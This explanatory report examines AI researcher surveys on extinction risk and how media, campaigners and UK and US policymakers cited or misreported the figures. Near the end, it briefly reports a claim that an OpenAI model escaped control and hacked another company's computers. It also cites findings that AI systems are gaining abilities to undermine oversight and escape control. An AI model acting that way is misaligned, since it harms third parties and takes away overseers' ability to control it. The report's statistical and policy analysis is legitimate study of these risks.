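# How AI expert survey results were cited in media and policy debates after 2023

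## What the surveys asked and what they found

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, sends the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. The group asks them when machines will be able to do various tasks, how fast AI will progress, and how good or bad the outcome will be for humanity. A handful of the questions are about human extinction or something comparably bad. From 2023 onwards, journalists, campaigners and legislators cited the answers to those questions, usually as evidence of what AI researchers believe about the danger.

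There have been four rounds, or waves, so far: 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each goes by the year in which people answered.

### Who got the survey

Grace and her colleague John Salvatier ran the 2016 wave with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. They wrote to 1,634 researchers with papers at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. The resulting paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), reports 352 replies, a response rate of 21%.

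For the second wave, AI Impacts contacted about 4,270 people, a random half of the 2021 authors from the same two conferences, because another survey team had the other half. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts' own results page, reports that 738 people (17%) answered at least in part.

The much larger 2023 wave drew on six publication venues instead of two, after AI Impacts added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). AI Impacts found email addresses for 20,066 authors, of whom 2,778 answered at least one question. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a response rate of 15%, which excludes the 1,607 addresses that bounced. With those included, the rate would be just under 14%.

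A response rate of 15% is normal for this kind of survey. The fullest account of the 2022 and 2023 waves is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect a rate closer to 10%. To raise the response rate, the researchers ran a pilot in which they offered one group $50 and another group nothing. The group offered money answered much more often, so they then offered it to everyone. The invitation described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, and did not mention risk.

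The fourth wave took place in 2024. Its results were still "coming soon" when Grace wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, around the time the journal article came out. AI Impacts has since published them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that summarizes the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". On its home page, the group calls this wave the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,778 respondents of the year before. All the results below come from the first three waves.

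### The wording of the risk questions

The survey's central term is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to consider what is feasible, whether or not it has been adopted, and to ignore jobs in which being human is essential, such as serving on a jury.

The five-outcome question has kept the same wording since 2016. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes to show how good or bad they expect its effect on humanity to be "in the long run". The outcomes range from "extremely good", with a surge in human flourishing as the example, through three milder ones (good on balance, roughly neutral and bad on balance) to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

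Two features of this wording matter when quoting the result. First, the answer is conditional, since even respondents who think HLMI will never arrive have to assume that it does when they split the 100%. Second, extinction is only the example in brackets, so a respondent could reasonably count a permanent world dictatorship in the last box too.

AI Impacts saw the second problem, and in 2022 it added questions to find out what people meant by "extremely bad". These are the extinction-or-disempowerment questions. All of them ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and they differ in what leads up to it:

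- The general wording asks about "future AI advances causing" this outcome.
- The loss-of-control wording asks about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it.
- The hundred-year wording, new in 2023, is the general one with "within the next 100 years" at the end.

Respondents are not told to assume HLMI in any of the three wordings, and only the hundred-year wording has a time limit. Each respondent gets one of the three at random. In 2023, about half got the general wording and about a quarter got each of the others. Because each group is a random sample of the respondents, a difference between the groups' answers must come from the wording or from chance.

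In 2023, 655 of the 2,778 respondents answered the hundred-year wording because, as AI Impacts explains, the others were given one of the other two wordings. This design has confused people, since the figures can suggest that three quarters of the researchers declined to answer. Of everyone who answered any question that year, 97% answered the five-outcome question and 95% answered an extinction-or-disempowerment question. The 2022 numbers are small, with 149 people answering the general wording and 162 the loss-of-control wording.

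### One set of answers, several headlines

Each of these questions produces a long list of percentages, and there is more than one honest way to boil such a list down. Suppose that ten researchers give the following probabilities for a very bad outcome (the numbers are invented):

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 50%.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. Here the fifth and sixth of the ten answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The mean is the arithmetic average. The ten answers add up to 103, so the mean is 10.3%. A share is the proportion of respondents whose answers fall in a given range. Four of the ten gave at least 10%, and six gave at least 5%.

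A reporter could accurately describe the same ten researchers' answers in five ways. The typical researcher sees a 5% risk, while the average estimate is 10%. Four in ten see at least a 10% chance of disaster, and most put the risk at 5% or more. A reporter who wanted to reassure readers could write that four in ten put it at 2% or less.

A few very alarmed respondents can move the mean more than the median or the shares. If the most worried researcher's answer goes from 50% to 90%, the mean rises to 14.3%, while the median and the shares stay the same. The shares are easy to misread because each involves two kinds of percentage. In "40% gave at least 10%", 40% is the proportion of respondents and 10% is a probability.

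### The results

The table gives the answers for the bad outcome in each question. The numbers come from Grace and colleagues and from the results pages for 2022 and 2023. A dash means the number does not appear in any of these sources.

| Wave | Question | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Five-outcome ("extremely bad") | 5% | 9% | – | – |
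| 2022 | Five-outcome ("extremely bad") | 5% | 14% | 48% | 559 |
| 2022 | General wording | 5% | – | – | 149 |
| 2022 | Loss-of-control wording | 10% | – | – | 162 |
| 2023 | Five-outcome ("extremely bad") | 5% | 9% | 38% | 2,704 |
| 2023 | General wording | 5% | 16.2% | 47% | 1,321 |
| 2023 | Loss-of-control wording | 10% | 19.4% | 51% | 661 |
| 2023 | Hundred-year wording | 5% | 14.4% | 41% | 655 |

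The five-outcome row for 2023 is similar to the example of the ten invented researchers, with a median of 5%, a mean of 9%, 38% of respondents at 10% or more, and 58% at 5% or more (this last figure is not in the table). The real answers also vary widely. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%, while nearly half put it at 10% or higher.

The median answer was 10% with the loss-of-control wording and 5% with the general wording, even though extinction through loss of control is only one kind of extinction from AI and so cannot be the likelier of the two. AI Impacts noticed this in 2022 and suggested that the cause was either noise or a known quirk of judgement, in which a more specific story feels more probable. The same thing happened in 2023, with far more answers. But the doubling exaggerates the gap, because people like round numbers and a median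 can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as the share answering 10% or more passes one half. That share was 47% with the general wording and 51% with the loss-of-control wording.

The same arithmetic resolves a small inconsistency in the journal article. In the abstract, 38% to 51% of respondents gave "at least a 10% chance", but a later sentence has "greater than 10%". The abstract must be right, because the median answer to the loss-of-control wording was exactly 10%, and it would have been higher if more than half of the people who got that wording had answered above 10%. The distinction matters because 10% is a number people are likely to give. The preprint of the same title (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, January 2024) gives the range as 37.8% to 51.4%, so articles with and without the decimals are reporting the same answers.

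The medians can also mislead because they don't form a single forecast. Each respondent's five answers had to add up to 100%, so the five means for 2023 do too. The five medians are 10, 25, 20, 15 and 5%, which add up to only 75%, so no "median researcher" could have given those answers.

### The answers that got less attention

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. These net optimists overlap to a large extent with the people who worry about extinction, since 48% of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. "Most AI researchers expect AI to be good for humanity" and "most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of something like extinction" are both fair summaries of the 2023 respondents, provided that "something like extinction"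 is understood to include other extremely bad outcomes.

Of the 1,329 people who were asked about safety research in 2023, 70% wanted society to prioritise it more than it does now, and 8% wanted less. In 2016, just under half wanted more. The survey defines safety research broadly. Its examples include making algorithms easier for humans to interpret and policy research on spreading the benefits of AI, so a respondent could choose "much more" without considering extinction.

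Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios for the next thirty years deserved. The spread of false information, through deepfakes for example, ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 73% for AI that helps dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

Other answers do not support a simple picture of scientists as frightened of AI. Asked what speed of AI progress over the following five years would make them most optimistic, about 35% of respondents chose a slower pace, 38% chose a faster one, and the rest chose the current speed. Fifty-five percent thought people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

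### What the authors claim for the numbers

In both the preprint and the journal article, the authors describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". They write that the predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", but count them as one useful piece of evidence among others. Their data give good reason for this caution, because two questions that sound nearly the same produced very different answers. The combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. For every *occupation*, the year was 2116.

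In the FAQ, Grace more bluntly calls the forecasts "rough estimates", and she thinks studying the issues more carefully would often be a better response than acting on the exact figures. She still considers the forecasts worth having because people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would be reassuring if it were true, and the survey shows that some researchers do. This finding about researchers' beliefs would hold even if all their probabilities turned out to be badly wrong.

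She also concedes that the survey can't show how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters when they had the chance, and she warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead if many of them had something else in mind. The journal article goes a little further and treats the similar answers to the different questions as a hint that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes people imagined did involve extinction or permanent disempowerment.

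Doubts about the survey's numbers go back to the first wave. AI Impacts' results page, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), says that a 5% chance of near-extinction deserves special note when it comes from the scientists who know the project, but concedes in the same sentence that the number could easily be "misuse of small probabilities or something".

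## How news reports and campaigns used the figures, and where they went wrong

In the spring of 2023, one claim from the survey became much better known than the survey itself: half of AI researchers think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. The claim has two possible sources in the 2022 wave, and *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported both. On the five-outcome question, 48% of 559 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. The loss-of-control wording, which only 162 people received, had a median of 10%, so at least half of them answered 10% or more. The phrasing of a claim often shows which result it is based on.

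### From a questionnaire to an airplane

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the founders of the Center for Humane Technology, did a great deal to spread the claim. They used it near the start of "The AI Dilemma", a talk they gave before GPT-4 launched in March 2023. Harris told the audience that half of AI researchers put the risk of humans dying out "from our inability to control AI" at 10% or more. He then asked them to imagine boarding a plane when half of the engineers who built it put the chance of a crash at 10%. The phrase "inability to control" comes from the loss-of-control wording, so this version of the claim rests on the 162 answers.

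Harris and Raskin repeated the airplane comparison on 24 March in a New York Times essay written with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Lohre reposted its opening in *Living with Artificial Intelligence, Great read about our future*. The three wrote that the survey had asked "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", and that half of them saw a 10% or greater chance of human extinction "(or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment)" from future AI systems. To their credit, they included the bracketed words, which other versions left out. But the number doesn't match the question they describe. "From future AI systems" sounds like the general wording, which had a median of 5% in 2022, so fewer than half of the people who got it answered 10% or more. The "over 700" are the 738 people who answered any part of the questionnaire. AI Impacts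 had chosen them for their papers at two academic conferences, whether or not they worked for a leading company.

NBC broadcast a more accurate version at about the same time. According to *Video Link*, a transcript on the Effective Altruism Forum, the presenter Lester Holt said that "nearly half" of the researchers in a survey saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". His wording was close to the original, and the figure was the 48% from the five-outcome question. In the same broadcast, Raskin rounded it up to 50% of the engineers.

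A month later, the physicist Max Tegmark used an asteroid analogy instead of an airplane one. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an article for Time, Tegmark (2023) wrote that, according to half of AI researchers, the chance of AI "causing human extinction" is 10% or higher, and further down he wrote "half of all AI researchers". He linked to AI Impacts' results page, which has both the 48% and the 10% median, so readers can't tell which he meant. Neither figure supports his sentence, because the question behind the 48% gave extinction only as an example and the one behind the median included disempowerment. The news site Futurism repeated Tegmark's sentence.

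By the end of May 2023, AI Impacts had listed ten notable citations of the 2022 survey on its results page. Five were in the New York Times, and the others included pieces in The Economist, Bloomberg, Vox and Politico.

### Did only 4% answer the question?

Fact-checkers criticized how few people had answered the question. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin pointed out that AI Impacts had contacted 4,271 people and that only 162 had answered the question about loss of control, which he called a 4% response rate. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology and the media, used the same count in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She also cited a remark by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell that only 81 people had put the probability at 10% or higher, and called on the New York Times and Time to print corrections.

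The counts are right, but the 4% is not a response rate in any useful sense. Suppose AI Impacts invites 100 people and 17 reply. To keep the questionnaire short, the software shows the loss-of-control question to a random four of the 17, and all four answer it. The other 13 never saw the question, so nobody refused it. The response rate is 17%, and the four are a fair sample of the people who replied. Weiss-Blatt mentioned that only some respondents got the question, but Sundin didn't, and he treated every missing answer as a sign of a weak survey.

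AI Impacts published a full reply on 31 October 2025. Most questions in the 2023 wave went to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. According to AI Impacts, an average of 96% of the people who saw a normal question answered it, and 90% of those who saw the most-skipped question did. Nearly everyone answered the extinction-or-disempowerment question in one of its three wordings.

That settles the matter for 2023. The reply is less accurate for 2022, the year the critics were writing about, because it isn't true that nearly everyone in that survey answered an explicit question about extinction or disempowerment. AI Impacts put the two wordings that existed then to a subset of participants, and only 311 of the 738 respondents answered either one. More people, 559, answered the five-outcome question.

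The small sample still made the figure imprecise. With 162 answers, chance can move a share near one half by about eight percentage points in either direction, so in the spring of 2023 "half" could easily have been 43% or 57%. The next wave, in 2023, removed most of this doubt, as 661 people got the same wording and 51% of them gave an answer of 10% or more.

Sundin also accused Harris, Tegmark and Harari of picking the more alarming of two similar questions. They may have, but it made little difference, because the five-outcome question, which had more than three times as many answers, still gives 48%. Sundin made a slip in his own summary when he wrote that twice as many respondents believed in a good outcome as in a bad one. He was comparing the 110 people who gave at least 50% to an *extremely* good outcome with the 50 who gave at least 50% to an extremely bad one, which leaves out most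 of the 559 respondents.

So "half" is roughly accurate for the survey's respondents, but applying it to "researchers" in general isn't justified. More than four in five of the people AI Impacts contacted never replied, and those who chose to reply might think differently from those who didn't. Weiss-Blatt objected that 81 people can't represent a field of hundreds of thousands, but the size of the field isn't the problem, because a few hundred people drawn at random can represent a very large group quite well.

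Omitting "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is a plainer error. A respondent who gave 10% may have had in mind a world where people are alive but have no say in anything. According to Techdirt, Harris posted on Twitter, beside a picture of a crashed plane, that "50% thought there was a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES," which excludes that possibility. Harris and Tegmark could have written that nearly half of the researchers who answered a 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. This longer wording would have served their argument almost as well.

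The airplane comparison is harder to judge. Sundin objected that there was no airplane yet, nor even a blueprint, and that asking researchers about the dangers of superintelligence was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. This is a good reason to distrust the exact figure, since aircraft engineers have tests and crash records and the respondents had nothing similar. But it offers little reassurance, because the Wright brothers couldn't have said that a jumbo jet was safe either.

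### The coverage of January 2024

Well before the next round of headlines, Grace (2023) warned in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that "median 5%" does not mean that 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome, which would be much less alarming.

The preprint on the 2023 wave came out in January 2024, with a long list of percentages for reporters to describe. The coverage was mixed across The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers*, Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*, and the popular science site IFLScience.

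| Outlet | What it published | What the answers support |
|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | "Nine percent expect extremely negative effects" | On average, respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a 9% chance. |
| Gizmodo | "Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction" | The median respondent gave a 5% chance to extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. |
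| Semafor | "a majority thought there was a 5% chance" | A majority (58%) gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. |
| Gizmodo | Roughly half of the optimists "give a non-zero possibility of human extinction" | Of those who thought good outcomes likelier than bad, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. |
| IFLScience | "The mean prediction put the odds at 5 percent" | The median was 5%. The mean was 16.2%. |

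The Decoder made a mistake similar to the one Grace had described, but with the mean instead of the median. It reported an average probability of 9% as a share of respondents. It seems to have done the same with good outcomes, reporting that 52% of respondents expected positive effects, although later in the article it correctly reported that 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Confusingly, Grace found that 9% of respondents a year earlier, in 2022, did give an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance.

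Gizmodo's headline presents one respondent's answer as the view of the whole field, so a reader would think that researchers had more or less agreed on 5%. On the five-outcome question, 58% of respondents answered 5% or more and 38% answered 10% or more, so only about 20% gave an answer from 5% up to just under 10%. Semafor's sentence is wrong for the same reason. Most respondents thought the chance was *at least* 5%, but at most about 20% thought it was exactly 5%.

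Semafor also wrote that nearly 58% of the researchers "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences", without saying that these researchers put the chance at 5% or more. Someone who puts it at 1% would also agree that AI *could* do this. Gizmodo's "non-zero" also leaves out the threshold, and would cover a chance of one in a billion.

The first sentence of Gizmodo's article gave 5% as the chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the survey question about loss of control had a median of 10%. Figures can also be attributed to the wrong survey wave, and AI Impacts itself has made this mistake. A footnote in its FAQ lists the medians by wave and labels the 2023 results "2022". Those results cannot be from 2022 because the four medians listed include one for the hundred-year wording, which did not exist that year.

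Most of these errors make the respondents seem less worried than they were, even in reports with frightening headlines. Campaigners in 2023 had instead overstated how worried respondents were.

Some reporters did better. The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) attributed the view to "the majority of respondents" and kept "5% or greater" in both the headline and the text. It also included Grace's remark to New Scientist that the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was more telling than the exact percentage. But it misapplied the forecast for 2047, which concerns machines that outperform people at every possible task, to a separate list of 39 sample tasks.

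BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* used the line "it gets even more scary" before quoting the preprint's abstract with every "at least" intact. Quoting the preprint was a sound way to report the figures, but it could also repeat the preprint's errors. IFLScience quoted a later passage that mistakenly says "greater than 10 percent" instead of "at least 10 percent."

### September 2026: names in place of samples

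Surveys played very little part in the largest public argument about extinction from AI so far. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post in which he accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%.

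Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set the two posts in a longer history, citing only the views of well-known people and no survey. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, had estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, Elon Musk had gone as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. The article also used the airplane comparison again, this time with Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe before takeoff.

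Other outlets also led with individuals. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted Paul Christiano, a longtime safety researcher, on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control, for which he gave no percentage there. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) accurately reported and attributed Hubinger's estimate. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) did the same, relaying a BBC report and jokingly filing it under the "shared-personal-beliefs dept."

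Reports in 2026 also repeated earlier mistakes. Maxwell's headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026), dropped "more than" from "more than 10%", just as Semafor had dropped "at least" from "at least 5%". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) opened with "AI researchers shook the world", although the researchers were a couple of people from one company.

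Survey figures and individual experts' estimates are not interchangeable, most obviously because the people are selected differently. Reporters quote people who are famous or have just said something startling, and by choosing whom to quote they can arrive at almost any number. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) puts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, at effectively zero. A survey also includes people no reporter would think to call, such as the quarter of the 2022 respondents who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%.

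The numbers also measure different things. Hubinger was talking about the death of all humans within ten years. Amodei's 25% covers outcomes that may fall well short of extinction. The ESPAI wordings include permanent disempowerment, and the only deadline in any of them is 100 years. In 2023, 41% of the people who got the hundred-year wording answered 10% or more, but this doesn't mean that 41% agreed with Hubinger's far stronger claim, since someone could give 10% for the century and 1% for the decade.

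A named estimate like Hubinger's is still evidence about the danger. Hubinger works on the problem full-time, and he could tell the public that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence under control, which no average of anonymous answers would have revealed. Most ESPAI respondents are not such specialists. According to AI Impacts, only 10.3% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. But however well informed Hubinger is, his estimate is hardly any evidence of what other researchers believe.

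Reporters would have struggled to find out what AI researchers believed that September. The latest ESPAI wave was two years old, and Axios itself remarked that AI had changed dramatically in a single year. Two months later, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. But a researcher can hold that policy preference while thinking that extinction is very unlikely.

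## How the figures and the extinction statement entered policy debates

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, with a long list of signatories. Politicians and civil servants cited it to show that experts were worried, from the British government's papers of October 2023 to Senator Bernie Sanders's events in 2026. The survey's extinction figures would have fitted just as well in these cases, and sometimes better.

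### A sentence and a list of names

Signatories of the 22-word CAIS statement agree that the whole world should make it a priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the best-known signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to the release, Meta's leaders had not signed. Signatories from outside AI research included philosophers, climate scientists and a former president of Estonia.

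The organizers wanted to make the subject respectable. According to its preamble, quoted in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*, the statement was meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took the worst risks seriously. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post announcing it, expressed the hope of moving the topic "further into the overton window", the range of opinions considered acceptable to voice in public.

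A list of signatures is a different kind of evidence from a survey because it doesn't show how many people were asked. If 300 professors sign a statement, they could be three quarters of the 400 who were contacted or fewer than 1% of 40,000. The list also doesn't show how likely each signatory thinks extinction is. A researcher who puts the chance at 1% could sign in good conscience, since a 1% chance of everyone dying deserves some attention from governments. Another who puts it at 20% might refuse because she distrusts the companies whose bosses have signed.

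ESPAI collects numerical estimates from a known number of respondents, but they are anonymous, so senators cannot call one of them to explain an answer. Its extinction questions also don't cover what governments should do, which is the only subject of the CAIS statement.

The Center itself blurred this difference in its press release. The heading, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", sounds like a claim about the size of the risk, but the statement says only that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The release also cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future, although AI Impacts' figures for researchers had been available since the previous year.

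The extinction statement came out between the 2022 and 2023 survey waves, so it might have affected the later answers.

### The British papers of October 2023

The UK government published two papers for the AI Safety Summit it hosted in November 2023. They show how officials treated expert opinion when both the survey and the extinction statement were available to them, though neither paper sets out government policy. The 2023 ESPAI results were not out yet, so the latest ESPAI figures officials could use were from 2022.

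*Frontier AI*, the UK government's main discussion paper, cites some surveys of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent saw a greater than 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035. A note identifies these as the 2016 and 2022 waves of ESPAI and a separate survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues. It gives 406 and 734 respondents for the two ESPAI waves, whereas the survey team reported 352 and 738. The note also mentions that critics had faulted the 2022 wave for its low response rate of 17%, although it gives a rate of only 20% for the other two surveys.

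The section on loss of control cites no survey figure. It reports that many experts think losing control of advanced AI is very unlikely, while many others think it is a real possibility and could be permanent and catastrophic. To support the second view, a note cites Hinton and Bengio and quotes the CAIS statement, adding that "over 100 AI professors" signed it.

This is a poor match, because the CAIS statement doesn't mention control. Someone could have signed it while thinking mainly of terrorists using AI to make a virus. The 2022 wave of ESPAI would have been a better source, because it asked researchers directly about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median answer was 10%, though anyone citing it would have needed to note that only 162 people answered.

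The second paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, came from the UK's Government Office for Science. It lists the 2016 and 2022 waves among many surveys since the 1970s about when AI might reach certain abilities, and warns that such surveys can suffer from small samples, poor design and selection bias. For this warning it cites Melanie Mitchell's essay disputing the survey's best-known claim, that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. That claim appears in the paper only through her essay, which the paragraphs on existential risk cite again, along with the CAIS statement and an interview with Hinton. Those paragraphs give no probability from ESPAI.

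The annex describes the odds in words, and according to its summary, many experts see an existential threat from AI as "highly unlikely". On the yardstick at the end of the paper, which British intelligence analysts use to turn such words into numbers, "highly unlikely" means 10% to 20%, and 0% to 5% is a "remote chance". The summary may not use the phrase so strictly, since it reports other people's views, and the main text has "very low likelihood", which isn't on the scale. But taken literally, the summary would give the sceptics the same range as Hinton, and ESPAI's usual median of 5% would count as remote.

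Neither paper's conclusion depends on a probability. The discussion paper calls for more research into the risks "regardless of likelihood", and the annex says only that there is too little evidence to rule out an existential threat.

Later official reports relied less on asking experts how worried they were. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which Bengio chaired, brought together about 100 experts to review the research, with an advisory panel that included representatives of 30 countries. A House of Lords Library briefing that covered loss of control took its evidence from this series of reports and from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models. The international report had found that some systems "have begun to display rudimentary versions" of abilities that could undermine oversight. The institute had found in December 2025 that some of the abilities a model would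 need to escape human control were improving. The Library noted that experts disagree about when, "if ever", this will become a significant risk. Unlike opinion surveys, this kind of evidence can show legislators how AI systems have changed, but it doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

### Witnesses and consultants in Washington

In July 2023, Amodei and Bengio both gave evidence to the US Senate. Other reports soon cited Bengio's testimony and Amodei's written testimony, which was for a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on principles for regulating AI. The British discussion paper cites Bengio for the idea that someone might deliberately give an AI system the goal of preserving itself. A consultancy working for the State Department cited Amodei on catastrophic risks. In both cases, the testimony provided an account of how things could go wrong, which ESPAI doesn't offer.

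At the Senate's AI Insight Forum on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" on 6 December 2023, Hodan Omaar (2023) quoted an expert survey other than ESPAI. Omaar, a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, told the senators that it was "no longer clear which AI risk scenarios experts find most plausible", quoting *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which Sam Clarke, Jonas Schuett and a colleague published in 2021.

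Their survey was much smaller than ESPAI and went to a very different group. They wrote to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, some of them at AI Impacts, and 75 replied. That 56% response rate was more than three times that of ESPAI in 2023, but most of the people they asked had chosen to work on the dangers of AI. The sample suited their purpose, which was to learn which routes to disaster specialists considered most likely, but it couldn't be used to estimate how many AI researchers are worried.

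Omaar quoted the survey accurately, but the sentence she chose describes the gap that Clarke and Schuett set out to fill, not one of their results. Her statement has no ESPAI figure, and its references don't include the CAIS statement. She wanted an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), develop tests for it, and prepare a plan in case anyone ever built it. She compared the fear of AI to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. She argued that halting physics research because of that fear would have been misguided. But the comparison only works if the chance of disaster from AI is about as tiny as it was for the collider, so the ESPAI figures would have been worth discussing, even if only to dispute them.

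Gladstone AI was the consultancy that cited Amodei. Its report for the State Department, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), is dated 26 February 2024, a few weeks after the preprint on the 2023 wave came out. *Defense in Depth* proposed far more than Omaar had: immediate safeguards, a new agency with the power to license advanced AI, and criminal as well as civil liability for the harm it causes.

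The executive summary makes the case for all this without citing any survey of AI researchers. Harris and colleagues write that executives and staff at the leading companies "have publicly acknowledged these dangers", and two of the sentence's three references are press reports on the CAIS statement. The signatures support this claim, because a chief executive who signs a warning about his own industry has publicly acknowledged a danger, regardless of what proportion of people signed. The press reports are less precise. In Time's headline, chief executives say that AI is "as risky as pandemics and nuclear war", the same mistake as in the Center's press release.

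The summary also mentions conversations with "over two hundred stakeholders" in governments, cloud companies, safety organizations and AI labs. This figure isn't comparable to the smaller number of people who answered ESPAI's loss-of-control question in 2022, because the consultants chose whom to talk to and the summary doesn't report how many stakeholders agreed with the plan.

### Senator Sanders in 2026

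Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, did more than anyone else in Congress in 2026 to bring extinction from AI into legislative debate. On 29 April he held a panel at the Capitol with two researchers from North America and two from China. As Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reported, he cited the CAIS statement, correctly describing it as a call by hundreds of researchers and three chief executives to treat extinction from AI as a global priority. He said the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat despite such warnings.

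The numbers at the event were individual estimates. All four panelists agreed that warnings such as that of Hinton, who puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%, were not overstated. Max Tegmark, who had cited the views of half of all AI researchers in Time three years earlier, now gave his own estimate, saying the risk was "likely to be a lot higher than 20%". He was talking about the collapse of civilization, which people could survive, so his figure isn't directly comparable with Hinton's. At about the same time, according to Kashmir Reader, Sanders quoted Hinton's range in a long post on X while promoting a bill to pause data center construction.

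Sanders told the panel that 95% of Americans opposed an uncontrolled race to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at everything. He took that figure from a survey, but he cited famous scientists on how dangerous the technology was.

On 10 August, Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand a pause. He gave no probability, but wrote that OpenAI had lost control of a model, which had then hacked into another company's computers, and that AI had helped to create new viruses. He also quoted the companies' own promises to stop if their systems became too dangerous, and a warning by some of their scientists that progress could outrun people's ability to control it.

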